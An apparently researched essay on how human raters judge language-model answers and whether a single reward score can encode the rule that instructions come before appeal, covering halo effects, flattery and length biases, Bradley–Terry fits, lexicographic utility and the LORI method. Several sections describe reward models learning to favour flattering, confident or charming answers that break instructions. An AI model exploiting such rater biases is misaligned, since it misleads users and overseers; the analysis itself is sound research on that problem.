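Factor analysis starts with several ratings of each answer, such as ratings for accuracy, style and trustworthiness. If the ratings rise and fall together, the analyst can replace them with fewer underlying quantities, called factors, and calculate how much of the variation each factor accounts for.

One large factor can appear because raters form an overall impression and let it influence every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. It can also appear because some answers are better in every respect. The ratings look the same in both cases, so the analyst needs other evidence to tell them apart.

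Hosking and colleagues found evidence of a halo effect, in which a rater's opinion of one attribute affects their judgement of others. They occasionally showed raters an answer that a model had written to a different request. Such an answer deserves a low mark for relevance, but the mismatch doesn't make its facts less accurate, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. Raters still reported more factual errors and self-contradiction in these answers, but not more repetition, refusals or formatting errors. The halo effect seems to have affected the judgements that take some work, but not those a rater can make just by looking.

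### What the studies of 2023 and 2024 found

In the regression by Hosking and colleagues, refusing to answer lowered the overall score more than any other error. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request also lowered it, but by much less. Raters may have missed some factual errors, rather than minding them less than refusals. Agreement between raters was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement, and checking a fact takes far more effort than recognising a refusal.

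The experiment on tone supports this second reading. Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers found, and the gap was larger when the answer was assertive. Assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. A confident tone can therefore make raters more likely to miss a false statement and also lead them to score the answer higher.

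Tone had no significant effect on how often raters reported formatting errors, perhaps because they answered a narrow yes-or-no question about each output.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports a similar experimental result. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes, which are flaws a rater sees immediately.

In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied 5,000 choices between summaries of Reddit posts, which OpenAI had collected to train a summarising model. To rank attributes, they counted each attribute found only in the winning summary as beating each attribute found only in the losing one. The strongest attribute was serving the same purpose as the original post, such as asking for advice, and the weakest was containing many invented facts. Having no invented facts came only seventh. This method can credit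 attributes that had no influence on the choice. For example, if people preferred one notice to another for some other reason, but it also happened to be shorter and the other gave the date, "short" would still count as beating "gives the date".

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, used a simpler measure. They counted the pairs in which people preferred the answer with more of an attribute, subtracted the pairs in which they preferred the one with less, and divided by the total. For summaries, matching the purpose of the post again came first, with a score of 0.596. If there are no ties, the better-matched summary won 80 percent of the time. This result is not fully independent confirmation, because the summaries come from the same OpenAI collection. For answers to questions on an academic forum, no attribute stood out.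 The highest score was 0.248, for whether the answer dealt with the core question, or a 62 percent win rate if there are again no ties. Oh and colleagues took one attribute at a time, so any of these scores may partly reflect other attributes.

Of these early studies, the one by Li and colleagues gives the most evidence on instruction following. They took 5,240 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, covering many kinds of request, and had GPT-4-Turbo judge which answer had more of each attribute. One attribute was satisfying the explicit constraints in the request, which applied to 1,418 of the requests. It had the largest weight in everyday tasks and the third largest in creative writing. It was not among the top three for advice, where the leading attributes were rich information, length and good formatting, or for conversation, where they were length, friendliness and freedom from severe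 errors.

People also disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits, and liked answers that agreed with opinions they had expressed. They seemed fairly tolerant of mistakes. With everything else equal, an answer with fewer severe errors won 63 percent of the time, and having fewer minor errors made no difference. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge instead, the answer with fewer severe errors won 76 percent of the time.

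Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced models are. But GPT-4-Turbo, one of the models tested, also supplied the list of errors, so it would naturally prefer answers in which it had found fewer. The highest figure among the other 31 models was 65 percent, barely above the human figure.

### HUMAINE and the price of flattery

The largest recent source is Prolific's June 2026 report, *The State of HUMAINE*. Each participant talks to two unnamed models about a subject of their choice, compares them on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, and then picks an overall winner. The report covers 51 models, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States, and 50,769 votes with a clear winner. Prolific sells access to raters, so it stands to gain if developers believe ordinary people judge models well.

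Prolific had a language model score the conversations on other attributes, including how well the model in each conversation achieved the user's goal. It then counted "taste wins", in which the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, and "cheap wins", in which a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. There were 2.49 taste wins for each cheap win, whereas random voting should have produced about equal numbers. So when effectiveness and surface appeal favoured different answers, people chose the more effective one roughly 71 percent of the time.

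Prolific presents this as good news about the crowd, and it partly is, but the ratio seems to be based on a minority of the votes. Prolific also reports that the share of contests decided on surface features has risen from 6.6 percent towards 9 percent, while the lead of taste wins has shrunk from about 10 points to about 6. If the contests "decided on surface" are the cheap wins, then taste wins and cheap wins together make up only about a quarter of the votes, and the ratio has recently been well below 2.49. Prolific attributes these changes to models becoming more alike in substance, which leaves more contests to be decided by flattery.

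The report also gives each attribute's effect as an odds ratio, which is the number that multiplies an answer's odds of winning when its advantage on that attribute grows by one standard deviation.

| Attribute | All votes pooled | With each model's strength held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Allowing for model strength reduces the estimated effect of flattery from 1.33 to 1.12, a drop of about 60 percent on the log scale. This implies that the models that flattered more also tended to win more for other reasons. Prolific instead attributes the drop to weak models that happen to flatter, but if flattering models were weaker, pooling the votes would understate the effect of flattery. Under either explanation, 1.12 is the better estimate of the effect of flattery itself, and it raises the chance of winning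 an even contest from 50 to 53 percent. A reward model trained on the pooled votes, with no term for which model wrote each answer, could learn the larger effect.

These numbers give a rough rate of exchange between achieving the goal and flattery. The logarithm of 1.28 is a little over twice the logarithm of 1.12, so an answer that is one standard deviation worse at achieving the goal could make up for it by being a little over two standard deviations more flattering. This assumes people trade one for the other, but a weighted sum can also fit the choices of people who don't, as the next section explains.

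Flattery is not the kind of appeal that raters reward most. Prolific found an odds ratio of 1.31 for engagement, which falls only to 1.23 after adjusting for how well the answer achieved the goal. Prolific classes engagement as part of good taste. But if an engaging manner wins votes whether or not the answer did its job, it works much like the warmth of notice B, and counting it as appeal would make the crowd look less severe. Prolific also found that answers with better-calibrated confidence were slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91), which agrees with the earlier studies.

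In a factor analysis, one factor accounted for 65 percent of the variation in the five ratings, which Prolific interprets as a halo effect. Its best attempts to predict the winner from the conversation were right about 66 percent of the time, and it suspects that the two percentages are related. But they measure different things, because guessing would already predict half of the winners. A better reason to expect a limit on prediction is that many pairs are close. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked the preferred summary in 81 percent of pairs where the rater had called it "definitely" better, and in 61 percent where the rater had said "possibly".

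Prolific tried to improve prediction by showing a language model some of the choices and asking it to explain them. The explanations sounded confident and reasonable, but when Prolific turned them into attributes and scored new conversations without revealing the winner, prediction got 1.4 points worse. A plausible explanation of people's choices may have nothing to do with their actual reasons.

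Even with a strong common factor, about 17 percent of voters picked a winner that they had rated worse on at least one of the four dimensions. These votes show the trade-off directly, because the same person gave both the ratings and the choice. On average, these voters rated their likelihood of using the winner again at 4.27 out of 5, compared with 4.52 for voters whose ratings all favored the same option.

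The project's research paper, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), covers 28 models and 23,404 participants. It reports that people declared a tie 65 percent of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10 percent of the time when choosing an overall winner. Most people could pick a favourite without seeing a difference in how much they trusted the two models.

### Why another company found that people like long answers

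Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about length. Scale, which also sells human data to AI developers, runs a chat application that sometimes shows users two answers to their latest message and asks which they prefer. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 percent. Users also favoured answers that had more formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale suspects that people read a longer wait as a sign of careful thought.

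Those win rates aren't adjusted for model strength, but that doesn't explain the disagreement. Scale's full analysis accounts for each model's strength and still finds a preference for length, as do the analyses of Chatbot Arena. Prolific finds no gain from length even in its pooled figures.

Length may stand in for completeness. Scale's analysis has no measure of how good an answer is, so it would attribute the win to length whenever a more complete answer won. This may well partly explain Scale's result, but it implies that longer answers are usually more complete, and in Prolific's data length had almost no correlation with achieving the goal (−0.02).

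A more likely reason is that the two companies asked people to compare different things. Scale's users judged single answers in the middle of a conversation, where a long answer can seem to offer more. Prolific's participants judged whole conversations after having both. They had to read everything, and they could ask for more detail when an answer was too short, so a short answer was less of a drawback. A model that gives poor answers may also produce a longer conversation, because the user has to keep asking.

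The participants also differed. Prolific recruits people from the general population of two countries. Scale's users come from all over the world, their median age is 31, and nearly nine in ten have a college degree. Prolific's votes also run to June 2026, nine months after Scale's report, and the models had changed by then. Finally, 2,000 tokens is a very large difference in length, roughly three pages of text, and people who prefer three pages to a paragraph may not prefer 400 words to 300. Nobody appears to have tested these explanations against each other.

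### The same attribute can win in one dataset and lose in another

Such disagreements are common. Movva and colleagues used software to find recurring differences between the paired answers in seven datasets, rather than choosing attributes in advance. They had a language model describe each difference, then estimated its effect on the win rate with length held constant. Jokes raised an answer's win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in a dataset that Anthropic had collected. Refusing a request, often a harmful one, lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points on Chatbot Arena. In Anthropic's dataset, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points.

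Annotators within one dataset also differ. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Yet an estimated 18 percent of annotators preferred paragraphs, so a single weight on formatting would misrepresent their preferences.

A weight can easily mislead a reader. In Community Alignment, for example, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points. Three quarters of the annotators described their politics as centre or left, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely reason. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had nothing to do with the requests. The annotators may have been marking answers down for including something that nobody asked for, in which case the weight reflects instruction following, even though it looks like a political attitude.

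Whichever explanation is right, a reward model can learn the pattern. Movva and colleagues tested this with the refusals by reversing the labels on up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal, then retraining a small reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test reached 46 percent, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on the original labels and 25 percent for guessing.

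### Which studies measured instruction following

Much of this research concerns attributes that resemble instruction following but differ from it. For example, an answer can address the core question or serve the user's purpose and still break a word limit.

| Study | Closest measure to instruction following | Explicit instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Meets the format and length requirements in the prompt | Yes, of these two kinds |
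| Li and colleagues | Satisfies the constraints stated in the request | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Summary serves the same purpose as the post | No |
| Oh and colleagues | Answers the core question | No |
| Prolific | Achieves the user's goal | No |
| Movva and colleagues | Gives a direct, on-topic reply | No |
| LMSYS, LMArena, Scale AI | None | No |

The design used by Movva and colleagues comes closest to ruling the question out. Their software identified attributes by comparing answers without the request, and they removed requests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Adding the request did not improve their predictions. They suggest this is because answers often repeat the request's important details, such as a trip to Rome for under $1,000 mentioned at the start of an answer. This wouldn't help with the notices, because the missing requirement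 appears only in the request.

Even the two studies that measured explicit instructions would have trouble with notice B. None of the ten errors that Hosking and colleagues listed clearly covers leaving out something the user asked for. Li and colleagues' constraint measure would cover it, but it records only which answer satisfied the constraints better, so omitting the closing date counts the same as running one word over the limit. The measure also depends on GPT-4-Turbo's judgements, and the researchers who checked those judgements on attributes of this kind agreed with 85.5 percent of them.

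To estimate how much the date affects raters' judgements, an analyst would need a program or a careful person to check each requirement, and enough pairs in which only the more appealing answer fails. Ordinary collections of votes may contain few such pairs, since a model that writes well usually follows simple instructions too.

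## Whether one reward score can express the rule that instructions come first

Even if a developer had many pairs in which only the more appealing answer breaks an instruction, and raters always chose the other answer, the reward model would still have to express their rule as one number per answer. Whether one number is enough depends mostly on how the rule treats small differences and small probabilities.

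### A large enough weight

With 3 points for each requirement met and 1 for each point of appeal, notice B beat notice A by 15 to 14. If each requirement is worth 11 points instead, A wins by 38 to 31. Appeal runs from 0 to 10, so it can't make up for the 11 points lost by missing a requirement, and this weighted sum ranks every possible pair of notices as the lexicographic rule does.

For yes-or-no attributes, a weighted sum and the lexicographic rule always choose the same option if the weights are ordered from largest to smallest and each is larger than the sum of all those after it. The weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 meet this condition. The psychologists Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage worked it out, and Hogarth and Karelaia (2003) restate it in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*. For an attribute with a range of values, such as appeal, the sum must include the whole range,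 which is why a requirement needs 11 points and not 2.

The weights grow quickly if the requirements are ranked. Suppose the date comes first, then the word limit, then plain text, then appeal. The smallest whole-number weights that work are 44, 22, 11 and 1. Each further requirement doubles the largest weight, so ten ranked requirements would need a weight of 5,632 on the first. The weights don't grow if the developer only counts how many requirements an answer meets, because 11 points each is enough for any number of requirements.

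Appeal doesn't need an upper limit either, if the score doesn't have to be a weighted sum. For example, the score could be the number of requirements met plus appeal / (1 + appeal), which is always below 1. A then scores 3.83 and B scores 2.90, and B would stay below 3 even with an appeal of a million. A neural network can learn this kind of curve.

A score can rank two notices correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. If each requirement is worth 11 points, a dated notice scores one point higher than an undated one that is 10 points more appealing. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the dated notice a 0.73 chance of winning, but a strict rater would choose it every time. Raising the weight to 15 points increases the chance to 0.993, so a single score can describe strict and attentive raters about as closely as anyone needs.

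### Attributes on a continuous scale

So far we have assumed that a notice either meets a requirement or doesn't. Suppose instead that accuracy comes first and can take any value between 0 and 1, and that a rater considers appeal only when two answers have exactly the same accuracy. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no score can represent preferences like these.

If accuracy varies on a continuous scale, no single score can always rank more accurate answers higher and use charm to break ties. If one could, then at every level of accuracy a charming answer would score higher than a dull one, leaving an interval between the two scores. Any more accurate answer would score above both, so the intervals for different levels of accuracy could not overlap. Every interval contains at least one fraction, such as 3/8, so each level of accuracy would have a fraction of its own. But all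 the fractions fit in one endless list, and no such list can hold every point on a continuous scale, so there are too many levels of accuracy for each to have its own fraction.

A single score cannot always preserve lexicographic order, which compares responses on instruction following first and uses appeal only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) points out that a square has as many points as a line, but no mapping from the square to the line preserves this order. Only the attributes ranked above the last one cause this problem. If the date requirement is either met or not, one score can express the rule even when appeal is continuous.

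Raters can distinguish, and computers can store, only finitely many levels of accuracy, so in practice a large enough weight exists, though it may be very large. If a developer records accuracy to three decimal places, a difference of 0.001 has to outweigh all ten points of appeal, which requires a weight of more than 10,000. The score must then be precise enough to register one point of appeal on top of thousands of points for accuracy. Ignoring differences below a threshold, the remedy mentioned in the first section, stops such small differences from overriding appeal but creates another problem.

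### Ignoring small differences can produce a cycle

Suppose a rater puts the 50-word limit first but ignores differences of up to five words.

| | Words | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice C | 50 | 3 |
| Notice D | 55 | 5 |
| Notice E | 60 | 7 |

The rater picks D over C, overlooking D's five extra words because it is more appealing. The rater picks E over D for the same reason. But E is ten words longer than C, which is too much to ignore, so the rater picks C over E. A score would have to put D above C, E above D and C above E, which no three numbers can do. Preferences without such cycles are called transitive.

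Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for people who choose this way. The options were five gambles, from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Cards showed the chances as the shaded part of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Tversky screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who seemed to fit the pattern, and had each choose between every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six had circular preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five. One student took the larger prize in 75 to 85 percent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the more likely prize in 85 percent of choices between the two extreme gambles.

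In a second experiment, 15 students who had passed a similar screening chose between college applicants, with intellectual ability as the leading attribute. Their choices were circular in about 31 percent of the possible trios of applicants, compared with the roughly 20 percent that inconsistent answers from people with transitive preferences would have produced. None of the students had noticed the circular choices, and a few denied making them and asked to see the record.

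Later researchers have doubted these findings. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that Tversky's analysis did not allow for participants having different true orders of preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsider the data and conclude that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences in individuals is lacking. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fit any rule of this type. Tversky had looked for people likely to show the pattern and did not claim that it was common.

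A cycle in someone's preferences would not prove that they refuse to trade one attribute for another, either. People may compare two options attribute by attribute and add up the advantages. Tversky proved that, with three or more attributes, this method is guaranteed to avoid cycles only if each advantage is proportional to the difference between the options on that attribute. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares explanations of both kinds.

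*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward score can reproduce the preferences over a set of answers if and only if those preferences are transitive, so no score can reproduce a cycle. Replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with another would not help, because the proof assumes no particular link between scores and preferences.

Instead of using a single score, developers can train a model that takes two answers and estimates directly which one people prefer. Scalar rewards put all answers in one order, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) explains. A model of pairs doesn't have to, but it needs more data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) considers a case where a single score would have been correct. With K answers and the same number of labels, the upper bound on error is higher for the pair model by a factor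 of about the square root of K, which is roughly ten for 100 answers. A score draws on all K − 1 comparisons that involve an answer, while the pair model learns each pair from its own labels. Tuning can exploit the larger errors, so before switching, a developer would want good evidence that preferences form cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

For word limits, a simpler remedy is to measure the tolerance from the requested limit instead of from the other answer. If a notice of up to 55 words counts as short enough, C and D pass and E fails in every comparison. The order is then D, C, E, which one score can express.

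### Tuning on averages trades a small chance of failure for appeal

Even if a score ranks every pair of notices correctly, tuning a model on that score can teach it to break the rule that instructions come first. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so high rewards for good answers can offset low rewards for bad ones.

Take the score with 11 points per requirement. One version of a model always writes notices like A, which meet all three requirements and have an appeal of 5, so its average reward is 38. Another version writes charming notices with an appeal of 9, but sometimes forgets the date. Each notice with the date earns 42 and each one without it earns 31. If the second version forgets the date with probability p, its average is

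42 − 11p

This is more than 38 whenever p is below 4/11. Tuning therefore prefers a model that omits the date up to 36 percent of the time, although the same score puts A above B. A weight of 100 reduces the tolerated rate to 4 percent, and a weight of 1,000 reduces it to 0.4 percent, but no finite weight brings it to zero. (This matters only if writing charmingly makes the model more forgetful. If it can be charming and reliable at once, tuning has no reason to give up either.)

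Shakerinava and colleagues trace this behaviour to an assumption in the theory of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on a formal footing in the 1940s. Their theory starts from four axioms about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome some probability:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, a person likes one at least as much as the other.
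- Transitivity: there are no cycles.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one is better.
- Continuity: if one lottery is best, another is in the middle and a third is worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if maximising the average of a single number. Continuity allows the trade because it requires that, at some probability of an undated notice, the chance of a charming one exactly makes up for the risk. In the example, that probability is 4/11.

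In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that without the continuity axiom, people still act as if they compare averages, but each outcome has a list of numbers instead of one. They compare the averages of the first numbers and move to the next only in a tie. Hausner's theorem doesn't fix the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom, Safety First, under which two numbers are enough. The axiom assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it.

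If the undated notice is that outcome, a notice with the date gets (0, its appeal), and any notice without it gets (−1, 0). A model that always writes notices like A averages (0, 5). A model that writes more charming notices but omits the date 1 percent of the time averages (−0.01, 8.91). The plainer model ranks higher because its first number is higher. Two models with the same failure rate would be compared on appeal alone. The axiom also treats all failures as equally bad, so a charming undated notice is worth no more than a dull one.

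Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to tasks with many steps, in which each step earns reward and may lead to failure. They assume that what has already happened doesn't affect which future a person prefers. A step's reward then counts only in proportion to the chance that the remaining steps avoid failure. In their illustration, some locations carry a 10 percent risk. The best plan gives up a high reward when the route to it from the starting location is riskier, but goes for the reward when both directions are equally risky. An agent that merely lost reward for taking risks could cut through the dangerous area to shorten its route.

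As with ordinary rewards, one fixed plan of this kind is best wherever the agent starts. Limits on the failure rate (covered in a later section) do not guarantee this, and the best plan under a limit may have to choose some actions at random.

The approach has a particular drawback for language models, which choose each word at random from a range of likely ones. Almost any version of a model has some chance of leaving out the date, and two versions will hardly ever have exactly the same failure rate. Appeal, which only breaks ties, would therefore almost never affect the comparison. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, that such cases may be less common in practice, and that optimising for these objectives remains difficult. *SPA* (2025) puts harmlessness strictly before helpfulness in theory, but approximates that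 priority with ordinary preference pairs because enforcing it exactly is impractical for large language models.

### What labels teach when raters overlook the date

All this concerns which rules a hand-written score could express. A reward model has to learn its score from labels, which contain mistakes.

Suppose raters put requirements first but overlook the missing date 30 percent of the time. When they overlook it, or when both notices meet the same requirements, they choose by appeal, and a notice with a 4-point advantage in appeal wins 95 percent of the time. A developer fits a Bradley–Terry model with one fixed weight for the date and one for appeal.

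Pairs of responses that meet the requirements equally well determine the weight on appeal. A 95 percent chance means odds of 19 to 1. The natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94, so each of the 4 points of appeal adds 0.736 to the reward score.

Next come pairs in which one notice has the date and the other is 4 points more appealing. Of the raters, 70 percent see the omission and choose the dated notice. Among the other 30 percent, one in twenty chooses it anyway. Its share of the labels is

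0.70 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.715

The logarithm of those odds is 0.92. In the fitted model this equals the weight on the date minus the weight of four points of appeal (2.94), so the weight on the date is 0.92 + 2.94 = 3.86. Each point of appeal has a weight of 0.736, so the date counts as much as about 5.2 points of appeal.

If the undated notice leads by 6 points, the model therefore scores it higher and predicts that raters will choose the dated notice only 37 percent of the time. The raters would actually choose the dated notice 70 percent of the time. None of them has ever knowingly accepted charm in place of a date, but the model has learned to predict that they would if the notice were charming enough.

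That trade-off depends on which pairs the developer collected. The table shows the same calculation for training pairs with other gaps in appeal, assuming that the Bradley–Terry formula describes the choices of raters who judge by appeal.

| Lead in appeal of the undated notice | Raters who choose the dated notice | Fitted price of the date, in points of appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 75.6% | 3.5 |
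| 4 points | 71.5% | 5.2 |
| 8 points | 70.1% | 9.2 |

The extra appeal that the fitted score treats as making up for a missed instruction is always slightly larger than the gap in appeal in the data. A developer could check this by estimating that amount separately from pairs with small, medium and large gaps. Raters are probably trading one attribute for the other if the estimate stays the same, but if it rises with the gap, a better explanation is that they follow a strict rule and often overlook violations.

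A linear reward can misrank answers even when nobody overlooks anything. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports earlier proofs that a linear reward trained to the best possible fit can score an answer above one that a majority of raters, or even every rater, prefers. Because a few weights must account for many comparisons, the best overall fit may get some comparisons backwards.

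Reward models are neural networks, so they need not add a fixed bonus for including the date. A network could learn to score every dated notice above every undated one, but it would need training pairs that compare a very dull notice with the date to a very charming one without it. If no training pair has a charm gap above 4 points, the labels fit a strict rule and a fixed bonus of 5.2 points equally well, and they don't determine which notice the network will score higher when the gap is 6.

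Wide gaps may still not be enough to put instructions first. Suppose a model can give any score to each of 22 kinds of notice, which either include the date or omit it and have an appeal from 0 to 10. The developer compares every kind with every other equally often, and raters behave as before. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks notices by their total wins. The dullest dated notice wins the equivalent of 8.8 out of 21 comparisons, because it beats undated notices about 70 percent of the time and loses to nearly all the other dated ones. The most charming undated notice wins 12.2, so it gets a higher score than the dullest dated notice, even though 70 percent of raters prefer the dated one when comparing the two. In this setup, an undated notice outscores a dated one when its appeal is at least 7 points higher, which is hardly better than the linear model's threshold of 6.

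More attentive raters would solve the problem in this example. If they overlooked the date only 10 percent of the time, the same fit would rank every dated notice above every undated one. Collecting more labels from raters as careless as the original ones would not correct the ranking.

Combining the labels with Copeland's rule, from voting theory, would also help. It ranks each kind of notice by how many rivals it beats by a majority of any size. Every dated notice beats at least the 11 undated ones, and no undated notice beats more than 10, so the dated notices rank higher even with 30 percent oversights. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Ge and colleagues used the rule in 2024 to build a linear reward that respects both unanimous and majority preferences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also proposes training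 for the correct order, using classifiers instead of the Bradley–Terry model. Any such method still depends on most raters noticing the omission. If 60 percent overlooked it, the majority would favor the charming notice.

A small test of real reward models in *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) gives similar evidence. It used 50 instructions with five constraints each, and five answers per instruction that met from one to five of the constraints. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranked the answers with a Kendall's tau of 48.8 against human rankings, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A model trained to judge constraints separately reached 61.2. If there were no ties, the first model put about 74 percent of pairs in the right order and the second about 81 percent. The Bradley–Terry model made many mistakes even though the task only required it to favor answers that met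 more constraints.

### How well weighted sums predict people who don't use them

Market researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. They usually fit weighted sums to people's choices, though they suspect that many shoppers eliminate options or decide on a single attribute. The weighted sums still often predict choices well.

Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, had people choose apartments from sets of different sizes and recorded what they said as they decided. They expected the number of options to change how people chose, and a weighted sum to predict choices less accurately when people stopped weighing every attribute. People's use of attributes and the fitted weights did change with the size of the set, but the predictions did not become less accurate. A model can therefore predict choices well even when its weights apply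 only to sets of one size.

Another experiment compared the two kinds of model directly. At a German university, 142 people, mostly students, ranked 18 skiing jackets and also rated them one at a time. For each person, the researchers fitted a weighted sum and a lexicographic rule to 16 jackets and predicted preferences involving the other two. The weighted sum was more accurate on average for both tasks. The lexicographic rule did better for 35 percent of people when they ranked the jackets and for 25 percent when they rated them. Of the 50 people whose rankings the lexicographic rule predicted better, only 16 were also among those whose ratings it predicted better, about as many as chance would produce. Which rule fits better therefore seems to depend more on the task than on the person, so a developer can't just sort raters into those who trade off one attribute against another and those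 who don't.

In an earlier test with 32 smartphones that differed in more respects, the lexicographic rule predicted better than weighted sums. The extra options and attributes may have made it too much work to weigh everything. Requests with many requirements resemble the smartphones more than the jackets, but these experiments didn't ask people to judge text.

The two rules are hard to tell apart because they usually agree. Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* measured how often they agree in 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, sport and economics. The task was to predict which of two things ranks higher on some outcome, so the results concern facts, not preferences. Şimşek fitted a weighted sum to each dataset, then checked whether the most heavily weighted attribute on which the two things differed would have given the same answer on its own.

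When every attribute had two levels, only 17 percent of the fitted models had weights that met Martignon and Hoffrage's condition. Yet in the median dataset, choosing by the leading attribute gave the same answer as using the full sum for 96 percent of pairs. With numerical attributes, the figure was 85 percent. Much of the agreement comes from easy pairs. In the datasets with two-level attributes, on average about half the pairs had options that did not differ on any attribute, or one option that was at least as good as the other on all of them.

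A reward model can therefore agree with raters on most ordinary pairs and still have learned the wrong rule. In the calculation with the overlooked date, the linear model predicts all the raters' choices when the gap is 4 points but fails when it is 6. To find such failures, a developer has to test the model on pairs where the two rules lead to different choices, each pairing a dull answer that follows every instruction with a much more attractive one that doesn't. Tuning optimizes for high scores, so it is likely to produce the attractive answers on which the model fails.

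### Learning rewards in order of priority

A developer could fit several scores together with their order of priority, instead of fitting a single score and hoping that it behaves lexicographically. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) developed a method for this, called LORI, in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*. It needs only choices as input, not a list of attributes or their order of importance.

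For each reward, LORI asks whether one option is significantly better than the other. The chance that A is significantly better on reward i is

Pᵢ(A better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − εᵢ)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with two additions. The threshold ε is the difference needed before it counts as significant, and α sets how consistent the judgement is. The same formula with A and B exchanged gives the chance that B is significantly better, and whatever probability remains is the chance that the two are about equal. With two rewards,

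P(A over B) = P₁(A better) + P₁(about equal) × P₂(A better)

The second reward matters only when the two responses don't differ significantly on the first. Training fits the rewards and thresholds together, as for an ordinary reward model. With one reward and a threshold of zero, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With thresholds above zero, it can also produce cyclic preferences, which a single reward cannot.

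The formula can fit raters who overlook the date. Suppose the first reward is 1 for a notice with the date and 0 for one without, the threshold is 0.9, and α is 8.5. The dated notice then counts as significantly better with probability 0.70, the undated one almost never does, and appeal decides the remaining 0.30. If appeal works as before, the model predicts that the dated notice is chosen about 71 percent of the time at an appeal gap of 4 points and 70 percent at a gap of 6, which matches the raters. A single Bradley–Terry score cannot reproduce this, because it has to lower the dated notice's chances steadily as the undated one becomes more appealing.

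Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts' first priority was to keep the average white blood cell count above a threshold, and their second was to make the tumor as small as possible. After training on 1,000 of their choices between courses of treatment, LORI predicted new choices with 92.4 percent accuracy, compared with 89.1 percent for a comparable method with one reward. The error in its estimated probabilities was about half as large (0.103 against 0.214). Treatment plans based on LORI's rewards beat the simulated clinicians' own plans in 71.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 65.7 percent for plans based on the single reward and 75.1 percent for the best possible plans.

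LORI's advantage was not equally reliable in every run, as its accuracy varied by 2.7 points across five repetitions, compared with 0.6 for the single reward. Hüyük and colleagues also ran a control in which the experts used a weighted sum. LORI then predicted 96.9 percent of choices and the single reward 97.0 percent, so the more general model was almost as accurate when the simpler one was correct.

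They then applied both methods to real decisions about donated livers in the United States. The data covered 4,070 patients on the waiting list in 2019, 3,942 organs, and about 2.45 million comparisons between the patient who received a liver and one who could have. Each patient had an estimated need, based on how long they would survive without a transplant, and an estimated benefit, in extra days of life. The single reward treated one day's difference in need as equal to about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. LORI put need first. Under its ordering, no difference in benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than about 65 days, but benefit could decide between patients whose needs were closer.

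This matches the system, which offers livers to patients according to a score of how sick they are and then lets clinicians decline an organ in the hope of a better match. LORI recovered a priority that people had written into the rules, which is a useful test because the right answer was known. But Hüyük and colleagues gave the method only two measurements and reported no accuracy figures for the liver data.

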